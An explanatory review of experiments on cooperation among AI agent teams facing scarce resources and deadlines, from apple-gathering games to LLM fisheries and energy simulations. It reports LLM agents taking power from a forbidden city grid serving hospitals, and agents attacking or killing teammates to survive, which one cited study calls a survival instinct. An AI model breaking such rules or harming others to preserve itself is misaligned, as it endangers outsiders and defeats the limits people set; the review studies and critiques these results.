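# Cooperation and breakdown in teams of AI agents under scarcity and time pressure

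## What do cooperation, scarcity and time pressure mean for a team of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and observing the result. A team is a group of agents whose results depend on one another, such as robots that move goods around one warehouse, coding assistants that edit the same software, or personal assistants that book appointments for different people at the same clinic. Agents cooperate when they act in ways that leave the group better off than if each ignored the others. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use "problem of cooperation" only for cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Such problems often go unnoticed until resources or time run short.

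### Trained agents and LLM agents

A trained agent learns its behaviour in the game or task by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which a numerical reward strengthens the actions that led to it. In the games designed for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each agent keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each available action would bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to find out whether other actions bring more reward. It then updates its estimate using the reward it receives. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment.

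An agent trained by reward isn't told to cooperate, so it does so only where the reward has favoured cooperation. When designers reward the whole team for its joint result, helping teammates also raises an agent's own reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) warns that rewarding each agent separately can lead to self-interested behaviour that degrades whatever the agents share. Similarly, *CoopEval* (2026) cites earlier research on one-off games, in which agents that learn independently tend to settle on the selfish option.

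An LLM agent makes its choices using a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce language and code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the agent's cycle. In each cycle, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons about it, forms a plan, acts through a tool and writes the outcome back to memory.

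LLM agents have usually never practised the task on which researchers test them. In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), for instance, the agents receive only a plain-language description of the rules. Any cooperation they show has to come from the instructions in the prompt and from habits the model acquired in training. Those habits are sensitive to wording. According to *Exploit or conform?* (2026), whether a model recommends cooperation depends less on the material stakes than on cues about norms in the text it has read.

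This gives some reason to expect the two kinds of agent to fail in different situations. A trained agent has adapted its behaviour to the partners and the amount of resources it had in training, while an LLM agent's behaviour depends on how someone described the situation. The distinction is not sharp, because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, though seldom on the team task being studied.

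### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Suppose two self-driving vehicles, A and B, approach each other on an unmarked road. Each can keep to its left or its right. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem because everyone gains if their actions fit together, but it is unclear which of the workable combinations to choose. Neither vehicle can gain at the other's expense. Two vehicles that choose at random will still clash half the time, and five agents that must all pick the same side have a 1 in 16 chance of doing so at random.

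Studying the payoffs more closely doesn't help, because left and right are equally good. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when a game has several equilibria (outcomes from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone), the players also need some way to align their expectations, such as a message. A convention can also align them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this type of failure miscoordination and give another driving example. They tuned one language model on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which call for yielding to the opposite side. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though neither was acting selfishly.

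Agents sometimes fail because they act too much alike. Hasan and BusiReddyGari use the puzzle of the dining philosophers, in which each diner at a round table needs two forks and shares each fork with a neighbour. If every diner takes the left fork first, each holds one fork and nobody eats. A team made of copies of one model runs this risk because identical programs in identical positions tend to make identical choices.

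A social dilemma has a different structure. Each agent gains by taking more or contributing less, and all lose if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so two agents that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A promise from A to cooperate gives B little assurance, because A would still earn more by breaking it. The incentives have to change, for instance through a binding agreement or the prospect of meeting again.

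Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma using four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, S (sucker) for cooperating while the other player defects, and T (temptation) for defecting while the other player cooperates. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

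Their definition also includes the Stag Hunt, where fear is the only motive for not cooperating. Everyone does best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. Dafoe and colleagues treat the same game as a coordination problem. That label seems better for thinking about teams, because no hunter can gain by exploiting a willing partner, and the hunters lack only assurance that the others will cooperate.

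Real tasks vary in how much the agents' interests conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a fleet of warehouse robots as a case of pure common interest, whereas assistants that act for different customers share some aims and conflict on others. Poor results often have causes other than selfishness. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that lost nothing by passing on information a teammate needed, and some models still fell far short of what the team could have achieved.

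### Scarcity

A resource is scarce when the agents demand more than it can supply. The effect of an agent holding back depends on how the supply behaves, and three cases are common.

One form of scarcity is a fixed budget that is smaller than total demand. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) sets up such a case with agents that work for different researchers and share one overnight allowance of tokens, the units providers use to meter language model use. The allowance cannot cover all the jobs, and saving tokens does not enlarge it. A token that one agent saves is useful only if another agent spends it on better work before morning, so the agents have to decide which jobs to drop.

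A stock that regrows behaves differently, because what the agents leave behind produces more. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the stock from the flow that agents harvest, whose size depends on the state of the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version, a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the largest sustainable catch is half of what the lake holds. Five agents starting with a full lake can each take 10 tons every month. If they take 60 tons in total instead of 50, the remaining 40 grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, so the lake cannot supply a third catch of 60.

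The size of the initial stock is a poor guide to scarcity, since overuse by a fifth has emptied a lake that was full at the start. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore compares the start of depletion with the resource's peak renewal rate, and includes an abundant version as a control.

Access slots can also be fewer than the agents that need them. A test server or a fork in the dining philosophers problem is not used up and becomes free as soon as its holder releases it, but only a limited number of agents can use it at once. The capacity ratio measures this shortage by dividing the number of agents that a resource can serve at once by the number that may ask for it. Five diners with five forks have a capacity ratio of 0.4, since at most two can eat at the same time. An agent that holds back only has to wait a while. The team can still come to a halt even if the supply over a whole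 day is ample.

### Time pressure

A deadline ends the task at a fixed point, which researchers set either in turns or in real time. With a limit of 30 turns, an agent can deliberate between moves for as long as it likes without using up any turns. Deliberation does use up the time available under a real-time deadline, which may be set in seconds or hours. In a social dilemma, a known deadline also gives agents less reason to cooperate in the last round, because they have no future dealings to protect.

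Delay is a different pressure, in which agents don't see right away what another agent has done. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) studies it in a continuous version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs in the table above show why delay could matter. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1 for every round until the partner notices. Once the partner retaliates, both earn 1, which is 2 less per round than under mutual cooperation. If the partner takes ten rounds to notice, it must retaliate for five rounds to cancel the defector's gain, and for longer to leave the defector worse off.

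Delay can also harm agents whose interests don't conflict. If two agents use information a few seconds old and see the same server as free, both will try to take it. Simultaneous moves have the same effect on a small scale, since each agent commits before it can see what the others have chosen.

Thinking and talking also take time. *COOP²* (2026) gives its teams a wall-clock limit, so time spent on decisions can reduce the number of working steps they complete. Suppose a team has 600 seconds and each step needs 10 seconds of deliberation. It can complete 60 steps, or 40 if the agents also exchange messages for 5 seconds before each step. Those 40 steps must then be 50% more productive on average for the team to get as much done. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up energy rather than time when they decide what to do. In both cases, communication, the most obvious remedy for a coordination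 problem, uses a limited resource, and this matters most when the team has least to spare.

### Measuring a team, and telling fragile from robust

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Most experiments therefore report several.

The number of rounds survived is the natural measure for a resource that regrows. Piatti and colleagues count the months the resource stays above the collapse level, and define the survival rate as the proportion of runs that last the full twelve months. The comparable measure in *The Energy Society* is the number of rounds an agent remains active.

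A team that never fished would score well on survival alone, so a second measure compares what the team obtained with the best achievable outcome. In the lake, the best plan yields 50 tons a month for twelve months, or 600 tons. Agents that take all 100 tons in the first month get about 17% of that. For a fixed budget, Paliskara and colleagues similarly divide the value of the finished jobs by the value of the best possible selection.

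They also run a coordinator baseline, in which one agent receives every user's request and does the whole team's job alone. Comparing its score with the team's separates the difficulty of the task from the loss caused by dividing it. If the coordinator reaches 60% of the optimum and the team 30%, dividing the task lost 30 points. Selfish behaviour, duplicated work and information that never reached the agent that needed it may all contribute to this loss, so the cause can't be identified from the scores alone.

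Evenness describes how equally members share the benefit. One common index adds up the differences between every pair of members, scales the sum by the group's total and subtracts the result from 1. Another, the Jain index, divides the square of the total by the product of the number of members and the sum of their squared amounts. In a group of four, both give 1 for a perfectly even division and 0.25 when one member gets everything. Neither measures how much there was to divide. In Piatti and colleagues' runs, teams built on the model Llama-3-70B never got past the first month but still scored about 91% for equality.

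All these figures describe a team under one set of conditions. Cooperation is fragile if it holds in the conditions where it arose but fails after a modest change in resources, time, partners or team size. It is robust if it keeps most of its benefit through such changes, or recovers it afterwards. A good score under one set of conditions therefore doesn't show whether cooperation is fragile or robust. For example, a team of assistants might share a computing budget without conflict until someone halves it, and no result from before the cut would have distinguished that team from a more robust one.

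Even a perfect team produces less with fewer resources, so the comparison should use the share of the best possible yield that a team obtains. Suppose a team finishes jobs worth 90 when the best plan would yield 100, and a cut then lowers the best possible yield to 60. If the team now finishes jobs worth 54, its output has dropped by 40%, but it still obtains 90% of what is achievable, so its cooperation has survived. If it finishes jobs worth 20, its share has fallen to a third. Running the coordinator in both conditions helps explain such a fall. If the coordinator's share drops just as far, the task has become harder to plan, and cooperation may not be the cause. A team that obtains 10% both before and after the cut is stable, but it was cooperating little to begin with.

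*The Energy Society* cut the jobs on offer from 12 to 6 a round and compared the results with those of the original version. Piatti and colleagues instead made a change during the run. They introduced a greedy newcomer to groups of four agents that had had three months to settle, and compared the outcome with undisturbed runs. A change in the middle of a run can also show recovery, which separate runs under fixed conditions cannot. Researchers have not agreed how large a change counts as modest or how large a loss counts as failure, so "robust" means little unless the sizes of the change and the loss are known.

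## Does scarcity make agents less cooperative?

Scarcity makes some agents less cooperative, but results for LLM agents vary much more than the first experiments with trained agents suggested. Those experiments gave every agent the same simple goal, a reward for each item it collected, and agents with that goal came into conflict when items were scarce.

### Trained agents and the fight over apples

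Leibo and colleagues placed two agents in a small grid world called Gathering. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

The researchers varied how slowly apples grew back and how long an agent was out of the game after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, then measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents learned to be highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate did change with further training,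 it nearly always rose.

Reward alone can produce this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every 4 frames, because it has to walk between them. If a patch produces an apple every 2 frames, both agents can collect at full speed, and any time spent aiming is wasted. If the patch produces one every 8 frames, two agents who share it equally each get one every 16 frames. An agent that removes its rival for 48 frames then collects 6 apples in that time instead of 3, and loses less than one apple by spending ten frames aiming. An agent that fires at random early in training will sometimes get this gain and learn to fire more often. The agents in Gathering discounted future reward by 1% per step, so an apple 48 steps away still counted for about 62% as much as an immediate one.

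Leibo and colleagues also paired agents trained in plenty with agents trained in scarcity. The average payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the peaceful policies as cooperation and the aggressive ones as defection. An agent trained in scarcity could therefore exploit one that had learned to be peaceful in plenty.

Gathering tests only whether agents leave each other alone, since they have nothing to build or hunt together. The same researchers designed a second game, Wolfpack, in which both hunters earn a reward if they are close to the prey when one of them catches it. Wolfpack's payoffs also formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a factor that encouraged cooperation in Gathering discouraged it in Wolfpack. The effect of scarcity in Gathering may therefore not carry over to joint work.

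### When agents create the scarcity themselves

In Gathering, apples grow back at the same pace no matter how many the agents take. Perolat and colleagues changed this rule in their commons game, where apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and a patch stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode.

The agents began by moving at random, and apples stayed plentiful. Over about 900 episodes they learned to head for the densest patches, and then the stock collapsed. At the worst point the apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as when its members moved at random. An agent alone on its own map learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse wasn't due to a lack of skill. An agent that holds back when alone gets the later apples itself, but in a group others take most of them.

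After about 1,500 episodes the trend reversed. Agents learned to fire a beam at rivals when apples were very scarce, which left more for themselves, and with further training they also did so when apples were more abundant. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the stock recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. In another version, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there without exhausting it, and collected more than they did. Inequality rose on maps whose walls made it easier to shut others out.

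Scarcity produced conflict here, as in Gathering, but the conflict protected the shared stock, so the number of attacks alone doesn't show whether a group is doing badly.

Later researchers have mostly used Gathering to test remedies. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) confirmed that policies with different degrees of cooperation again produced the dilemma, then evaluated a learning method on Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes the agents' behaviour as code and receives feedback after each attempt. One version of the feedback contains only the average reward, while the other adds efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the four measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced.

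The link between shortage and attack also appeared in trained agents that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, used two such agents as opponents in a version of the commons game. These bots fired more often when they could see no apples, even with nobody in the line of fire. Their policies included attacks on other agents from the start, so their behaviour isn't independent evidence that scarcity creates aggression, but it does show that a learned response can persist where it brings no benefit.

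### A single tree

Mosquera and colleagues focused mainly on LLM agents. They used Commons Harvest, a game from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent tests, and translated the state of the map into sentences. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. The agents were told that apples grow back more readily near other apples and that a stripped patch never recovers. They could fire at one another but could not talk.

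In the harshest version, three agents shared one tree in a confined space. The researchers ran ten simulations with agents told to be cooperative, ten with agents told to be selfish, and ten with agents given no personality. The agents did not harvest sustainably under any of these conditions. Those told to be cooperative kept the tree alive slightly longer, but not long enough to earn noticeably more.

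Results from the ordinary map, which has six trees, may explain why the instruction helped so little. Agents moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often whatever their personality. The groups told to cooperate earned the least, mainly because they were reluctant to fire at agents who were stripping the trees. They treated cooperation as not attacking, although an attack in this game can save a tree. The failure with one tree therefore looks more like a result of poor understanding and missing communication than of selfishness brought on by scarcity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

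### The Energy Society: helping at a cost

In *The Energy Society*, five LLM agents earn energy by answering exam questions and spend it on every token they generate. A call to the model costs

C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning and the answer, S is the size of the model in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. With that exponent the cost grows with the square root of size. A call of 2,000 tokens costs 60 units for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9.

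A correct answer to an easy, medium or hard question earns 200, 500 or 800 units. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents who answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation from another agent can restart it. In each of 30 rounds, the agents first recommend actions to one another, then choose their actions independently. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. They ran each version five times, using the same five samples of questions for every version.

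Agents with the individual goal never donated. With the group goal, the agent built on Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate, and nearly all donations in the team went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. The Gemma agent itself shut down at least once in two of the five runs, which it never did under the individual goal. The two large models gained only about 0.4 units of energy for each unit they used, so donations moved energy from the agents that used it best to those that used it worst. The five agents were active for a total of 112.2 rounds out of a possible 150, compared with 109.2 under the individual goal.

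The scarcity experiment cut the number of questions available each round from 12 to 6. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent stayed active.

| Model | Individual goal, 12 jobs | Individual goal, 6 jobs | Group goal, 12 jobs | Group goal, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
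| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Sum | 109.2 | 106.4 | 112.2 | 107.6 |

Scarcity hardly hurt the small models. With the group goal, two of them did better. Nemotron's earnings per unit spent rose from 0.91 to 1.27 units, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.86 to 1.28. Both attempted more hard questions and got more of them right. They also had fewer options, so they used less energy choosing, which may have helped. Qwen3-8B was active for about five fewer rounds under either goal. The paper describes both large models as active for fewer rounds under scarcity, but its figures show a rise for Qwen3.5-9B with the individual goal. Because there were only five runs and their results varied widely, that rise and most of the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real effect.

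Helping also continued. The Gemma agent's donations fell from 29% to 24% of its actions, while Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 9% to 13%. There were still no donations under the individual goal. The Gemma agent now shut down in three runs instead of two.

The cut was mild, though, since six questions still left one for each of the five agents. Energy was the scarcer resource, as another variant shows. Setting α to zero halves the energy used per token for the small models and cuts it by two-thirds for the largest. No agent then shut down, and none donated under either goal. Donations depend on how many teammates need rescuing as well as on how willing the others are to help, so a rise in donations under scarcity doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become more cooperative.

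Talking also used up energy. Without the round of recommendations, Qwen3-8B lasted 27.2 rounds instead of 14.0 under the individual goal, and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 15.6 instead of 5.2. But agents chose the same question more often, with 21.0 collisions per run instead of 12.8, partly because more agents were still active.

### Upkeep and the claim of an inverted U

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes a more severe test. The Yerkes-Dodson law is a finding from psychology that performance peaks at a middle level of stress. Pasichnyk looked for the same pattern in 16 agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid with food and tokens to gather. Each agent used up food every turn and died when it ran out. It could gather, move, rest, train, trade with a neighbour or attack one. The prompt contained no advice on strategy.

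Pasichnyk varied the upkeep and kept the food supply constant. Trades peaked at 29 when upkeep was 5, and he concluded that cooperation follows an inverted U as upkeep rises. The table adds trades per turn to his figures.

| Upkeep | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Social share of actions | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 2.8% | 76 | 3 |
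| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 4.4% | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 8.4% | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 9.5% | 19 | 1 |

The right-hand side of the curve largely reflects how long the agents lived. At upkeep 7 the game ended after 20 turns, because all but one agent had died. Until then, trades per turn were about twice as frequent as at upkeep 2, and the social share of actions (here, attempts to trade) was the highest of any run. Pasichnyk notes that the shrinking number of actions distorts this share, but it also distorts the raw count of trades, in the opposite direction. Attacks are also hard to interpret, because their number fell from 76 in the first run to 19, but their share of all actions fell only from about 12% to 9%.

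The peak at upkeep 5 comes from a single game, so one unusually active game could have produced all of it. Only upkeep 2 was run twice, because a configuration error turned the planned run at upkeep 3 into a second run at 2. Trading was very similar in those two runs, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't show how much results vary at upkeep 5.

The experiment also had no condition of plenty, since some agents had to die even in its mildest setting. The eight food sites each renewed 3 units a turn, or 24 in total. Once the agents' initial stores were gone, that could keep at most 12 of the 16 alive at upkeep 2, four at upkeep 5 and three at upkeep 7.

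The evidence does support the more modest claim that agents can't trade much if they starve before they meet anyone with food to spare. In an earlier series with upkeep between 8 and 15, games lasted 5 to 12 turns, most actions were moves in search of food, and nobody traded at upkeep 15. Food supply also varied in that series, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

### DECIDE-SIM: the same models at three resource levels

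*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces DECIDE-SIM, a simulation that compares plenty with scarcity more directly. Four agents built on the same model try to survive 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units of power each. They can draw from a shared battery or transfer power to one another. They can also take 10 units at a time from a city grid, which the prompt forbids because it supplies hospitals and homes.

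Each agent starts with 30 units at the high resource level, 15 at the medium level and 10 at the low level, and the battery holds the same amount as one agent's starting supply. Agents need extra power only at the low level, where all four can survive without touching the grid if each takes exactly 2.5 units from the battery. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, running each one ten times at each level. This table gives the average number of forbidden draws per run for seven of them.

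| Model | High | Medium | Low | Agents surviving at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

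At the low resource level, the four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents spent about 69% of their 52 combined turns on the forbidden grid. Mohammadi and Yavari found that resources had a statistically significant effect on five of the 11 models. The other six behaved much the same at every level.

Need explains only part of that effect. For Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the rise came between the high and medium levels, although agents had enough to survive at both. One possible reason is that the simulation adds a warning of a personal crisis to the prompt when an agent's power falls below 5 units. An agent that starts with 15 units and takes nothing will see this warning before the end, while one that starts with 30 will not. These agents may have been responding to the warning more than to any real danger.

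Transfers between agents were close to zero everywhere. The highest average was 1.6 per run, for GPT-4o-mini at the low level. Mohammadi and Yavari see this as a basic lack of cooperation, but at the high and medium levels no agent needed a transfer. The low level is the real test, and the simplest way to cooperate there was to leave enough in the battery for the others. The two models that almost never used the grid obeyed the rule protecting outsiders, but their agents didn't leave enough for each other, and more than half of them died in a situation that all could have survived.

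The instructions also affected cooperation. The standard prompt makes survival the primary goal and warns against endless negotiation. In a separate condition, Mohammadi and Yavari added two directives. One told agents that they feel guilt after using the grid and an impulse to put it right, and the other told them that they feel satisfaction after giving or receiving power. Qwen 2.5 72B then made 19.4 transfers per run at the high resource level, where it had made none before. As resources shrank, its transfers fell to 9.6 at the medium level and 1.9 at the low level, while its forbidden draws rose from 1.8 to 20.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the same directives, showed no such decline, making 4.5, 4.1 and 5.5 transfers at the three levels.

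### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, went further and removed the resource altogether in their most extreme test. Their setting follows Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In this test, two LLM agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2. An agent can share energy, or kill the other and take its energy. The prompt doesn't tell the agents to survive.

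GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding one sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread in sharing also fits six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o went from attacking in five trials to attacking in one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, so the results don't support Masumori and Ikegami's suggestion that larger models are more aggressive.

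Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response to the added sentence as a sign that its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct. Sensitivity to wording explains the response at least as well.

It is also unclear whether this test measures cooperation at all. Two agents that stay still with 40 units of energy between them can live for about 40 agent-steps in total, and nothing they do for each other can increase that. In Piatti and colleagues' lake, by contrast, the fish that agents leave behind multiply. The Sugarscape pair couldn't know that the grid was empty, and in many trials they searched for food together until both died. The test shows which models will kill when they have little left, but it can't show whether scarcity stops agents from cooperating when cooperation would have helped them.

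### Objective, severity and model

Agents' objectives best explain whether they help each other at all. *The Energy Society* gives the cleanest comparison because it changed one sentence about the goal while keeping the models and questions the same. With that change, donations rose from none to 29% of one agent's actions. Halving the number of jobs had a far smaller effect. The added directives in DECIDE-SIM had an effect similar to that of the changed goal when resources were plentiful. However, telling agents to cooperate doesn't give them the skill to do it, as the results from the groups with a single tree show.

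The severity of scarcity also matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than the studies' titles suggest. *The Energy Society* left enough jobs for everyone, Pasichnyk did not test plenty, and Masumori and Ikegami's extreme test covered only severe scarcity. Only DECIDE-SIM took the same teams from plenty to real need with repeated runs, and scarcity clearly affected fewer than half of the models. Under the most extreme scarcity, cooperation falls partly because agents that die within a few turns have little chance to cooperate.

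Rule-breaking in DECIDE-SIM depended most on the model. At the low level, averages ranged from 0.1 to 36.0 forbidden draws per run, while the largest change within any one model between high and low was 11.6. But a model's behavior in one setting doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another. GPT-4o-mini never attacked in the Sugarscape test, yet it used the forbidden grid 8.4 times per run at the low level of DECIDE-SIM. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so the rates may already be out of date.

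Some of the disagreement arises because the games differ in what an agent can gain by hurting another. In Gathering, removing a rival leaves all the apples to the attacker. In one variant of *The Energy Society*, agents could use 10 units of energy to spoil a job, but this took up their turn and earned them nothing. They did it four times across all the runs, always under the individual goal. The two games involve different kinds of agent, so the comparison is only suggestive, but scarcity seems most likely to cause conflict when one agent gains directly from another's loss.

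## Why do groups of agents exhaust a resource they all depend on?

Groups of LLM agents exhaust shared resources for at least three reasons. Some agents never work out what will happen if everyone takes as much as they do. Some groups never agree on a limit, and in others, members exceed the limit they agreed on. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one feature at a time in a small simulation, usually of a fishery, and checking whether the resource lasts longer.

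### The rules of GovSim

The best-known of these worlds is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti and colleagues built for *Cooperate or Collapse*. In each simulated month, every agent privately chooses how much fish to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once, then shows everyone what each agent took. The agents discuss the result in ordinary language, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fish die out.

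In the earlier example, five agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake every month indefinitely. At 12 tons each they empty it in the third month, and at 11 in the fourth. But one month of overfishing does little harm if the agents then reduce their catch. If the stock has fallen to 80 tons and they take 6 tons each the next month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100.

The same arithmetic shows that a greedy agent comes out ahead only if the others help repair the damage. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. If all five then take 6 tons each for a month to let the stock recover, and return to 10 after that, the greedy agent ends the year with 126 tons and the others with 116 each. Everyone would have had 120 if it had kept to its share. If the group instead leaves the stock at 80 and takes 8 tons each from then on, the greedy agent finishes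 with 108, so it has hurt itself as well as the others.

### Results from 2024 and 2026

Piatti and colleagues gave their agents instructions that encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. They ran the fishery alongside two scenarios with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Eight of the thirteen models in their main comparison never lasted the full twelve months, and on average their resource collapsed within two months. GPT-4o did best, lasting all twelve months in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15), followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Teams managed the fishery better than the other two scenarios, possibly because it has only one quantity to track.

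Those models are now old, and experiments from 2026 give mixed results for newer ones. The control runs in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) match the original most closely. They used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In 72.5% of the 40 runs, the fishery lasted twelve rounds with at least one agent still active. The average over Piatti and colleagues' thirteen models works out to about 13%.

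Newer models probably account for some of that difference, but the games also differed. Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of the three scenarios. Each agent also needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out for good if it couldn't cover a shortfall from savings, so a failing group put less pressure on the lake as it lost members.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) also reports high survival in a game with four equal agents who cannot talk. Five of the six models in the main results preserved the resource for twelve rounds in every run. One of them was GPT-4o, which had a survival rate of 53% in GovSim, so the rules must explain much of the difference. Borah's game pays an agent a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking another $3 therefore earns the agent $1 and costs it $0.75, which makes overuse much less tempting than in GovSim, where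 an agent's payoff depends only on its catch.

Other changes to the rules make the problem harder. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the remaining fish by a random number between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling them. With eight GPT-4o agents and no leader, no group lasted all six cycles. Groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first cycle in all ten runs. They did so with an average catch of only 5 units per agent, which would have been well within a fair share in a group of five.

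### Failing to ask what happens if everyone does it

To see whether the failures came from poor reasoning, Piatti and colleagues gave each model short problems outside the game. In one kind, the model had to decide how much a single agent should harvest. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and scores on these problems accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' teams survived. The ability to calculate the sustainable limit while estimating what others would take accounted for 82%. These are correlations across a small number of models, and a generally stronger model is likely to do better on both the problems and the game.

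More direct evidence comes from an intervention by Piatti and colleagues, who added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The sentence applies what moral psychologists call universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Teams survived about four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. This average excludes two cases where survival was already at its maximum, and Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test.

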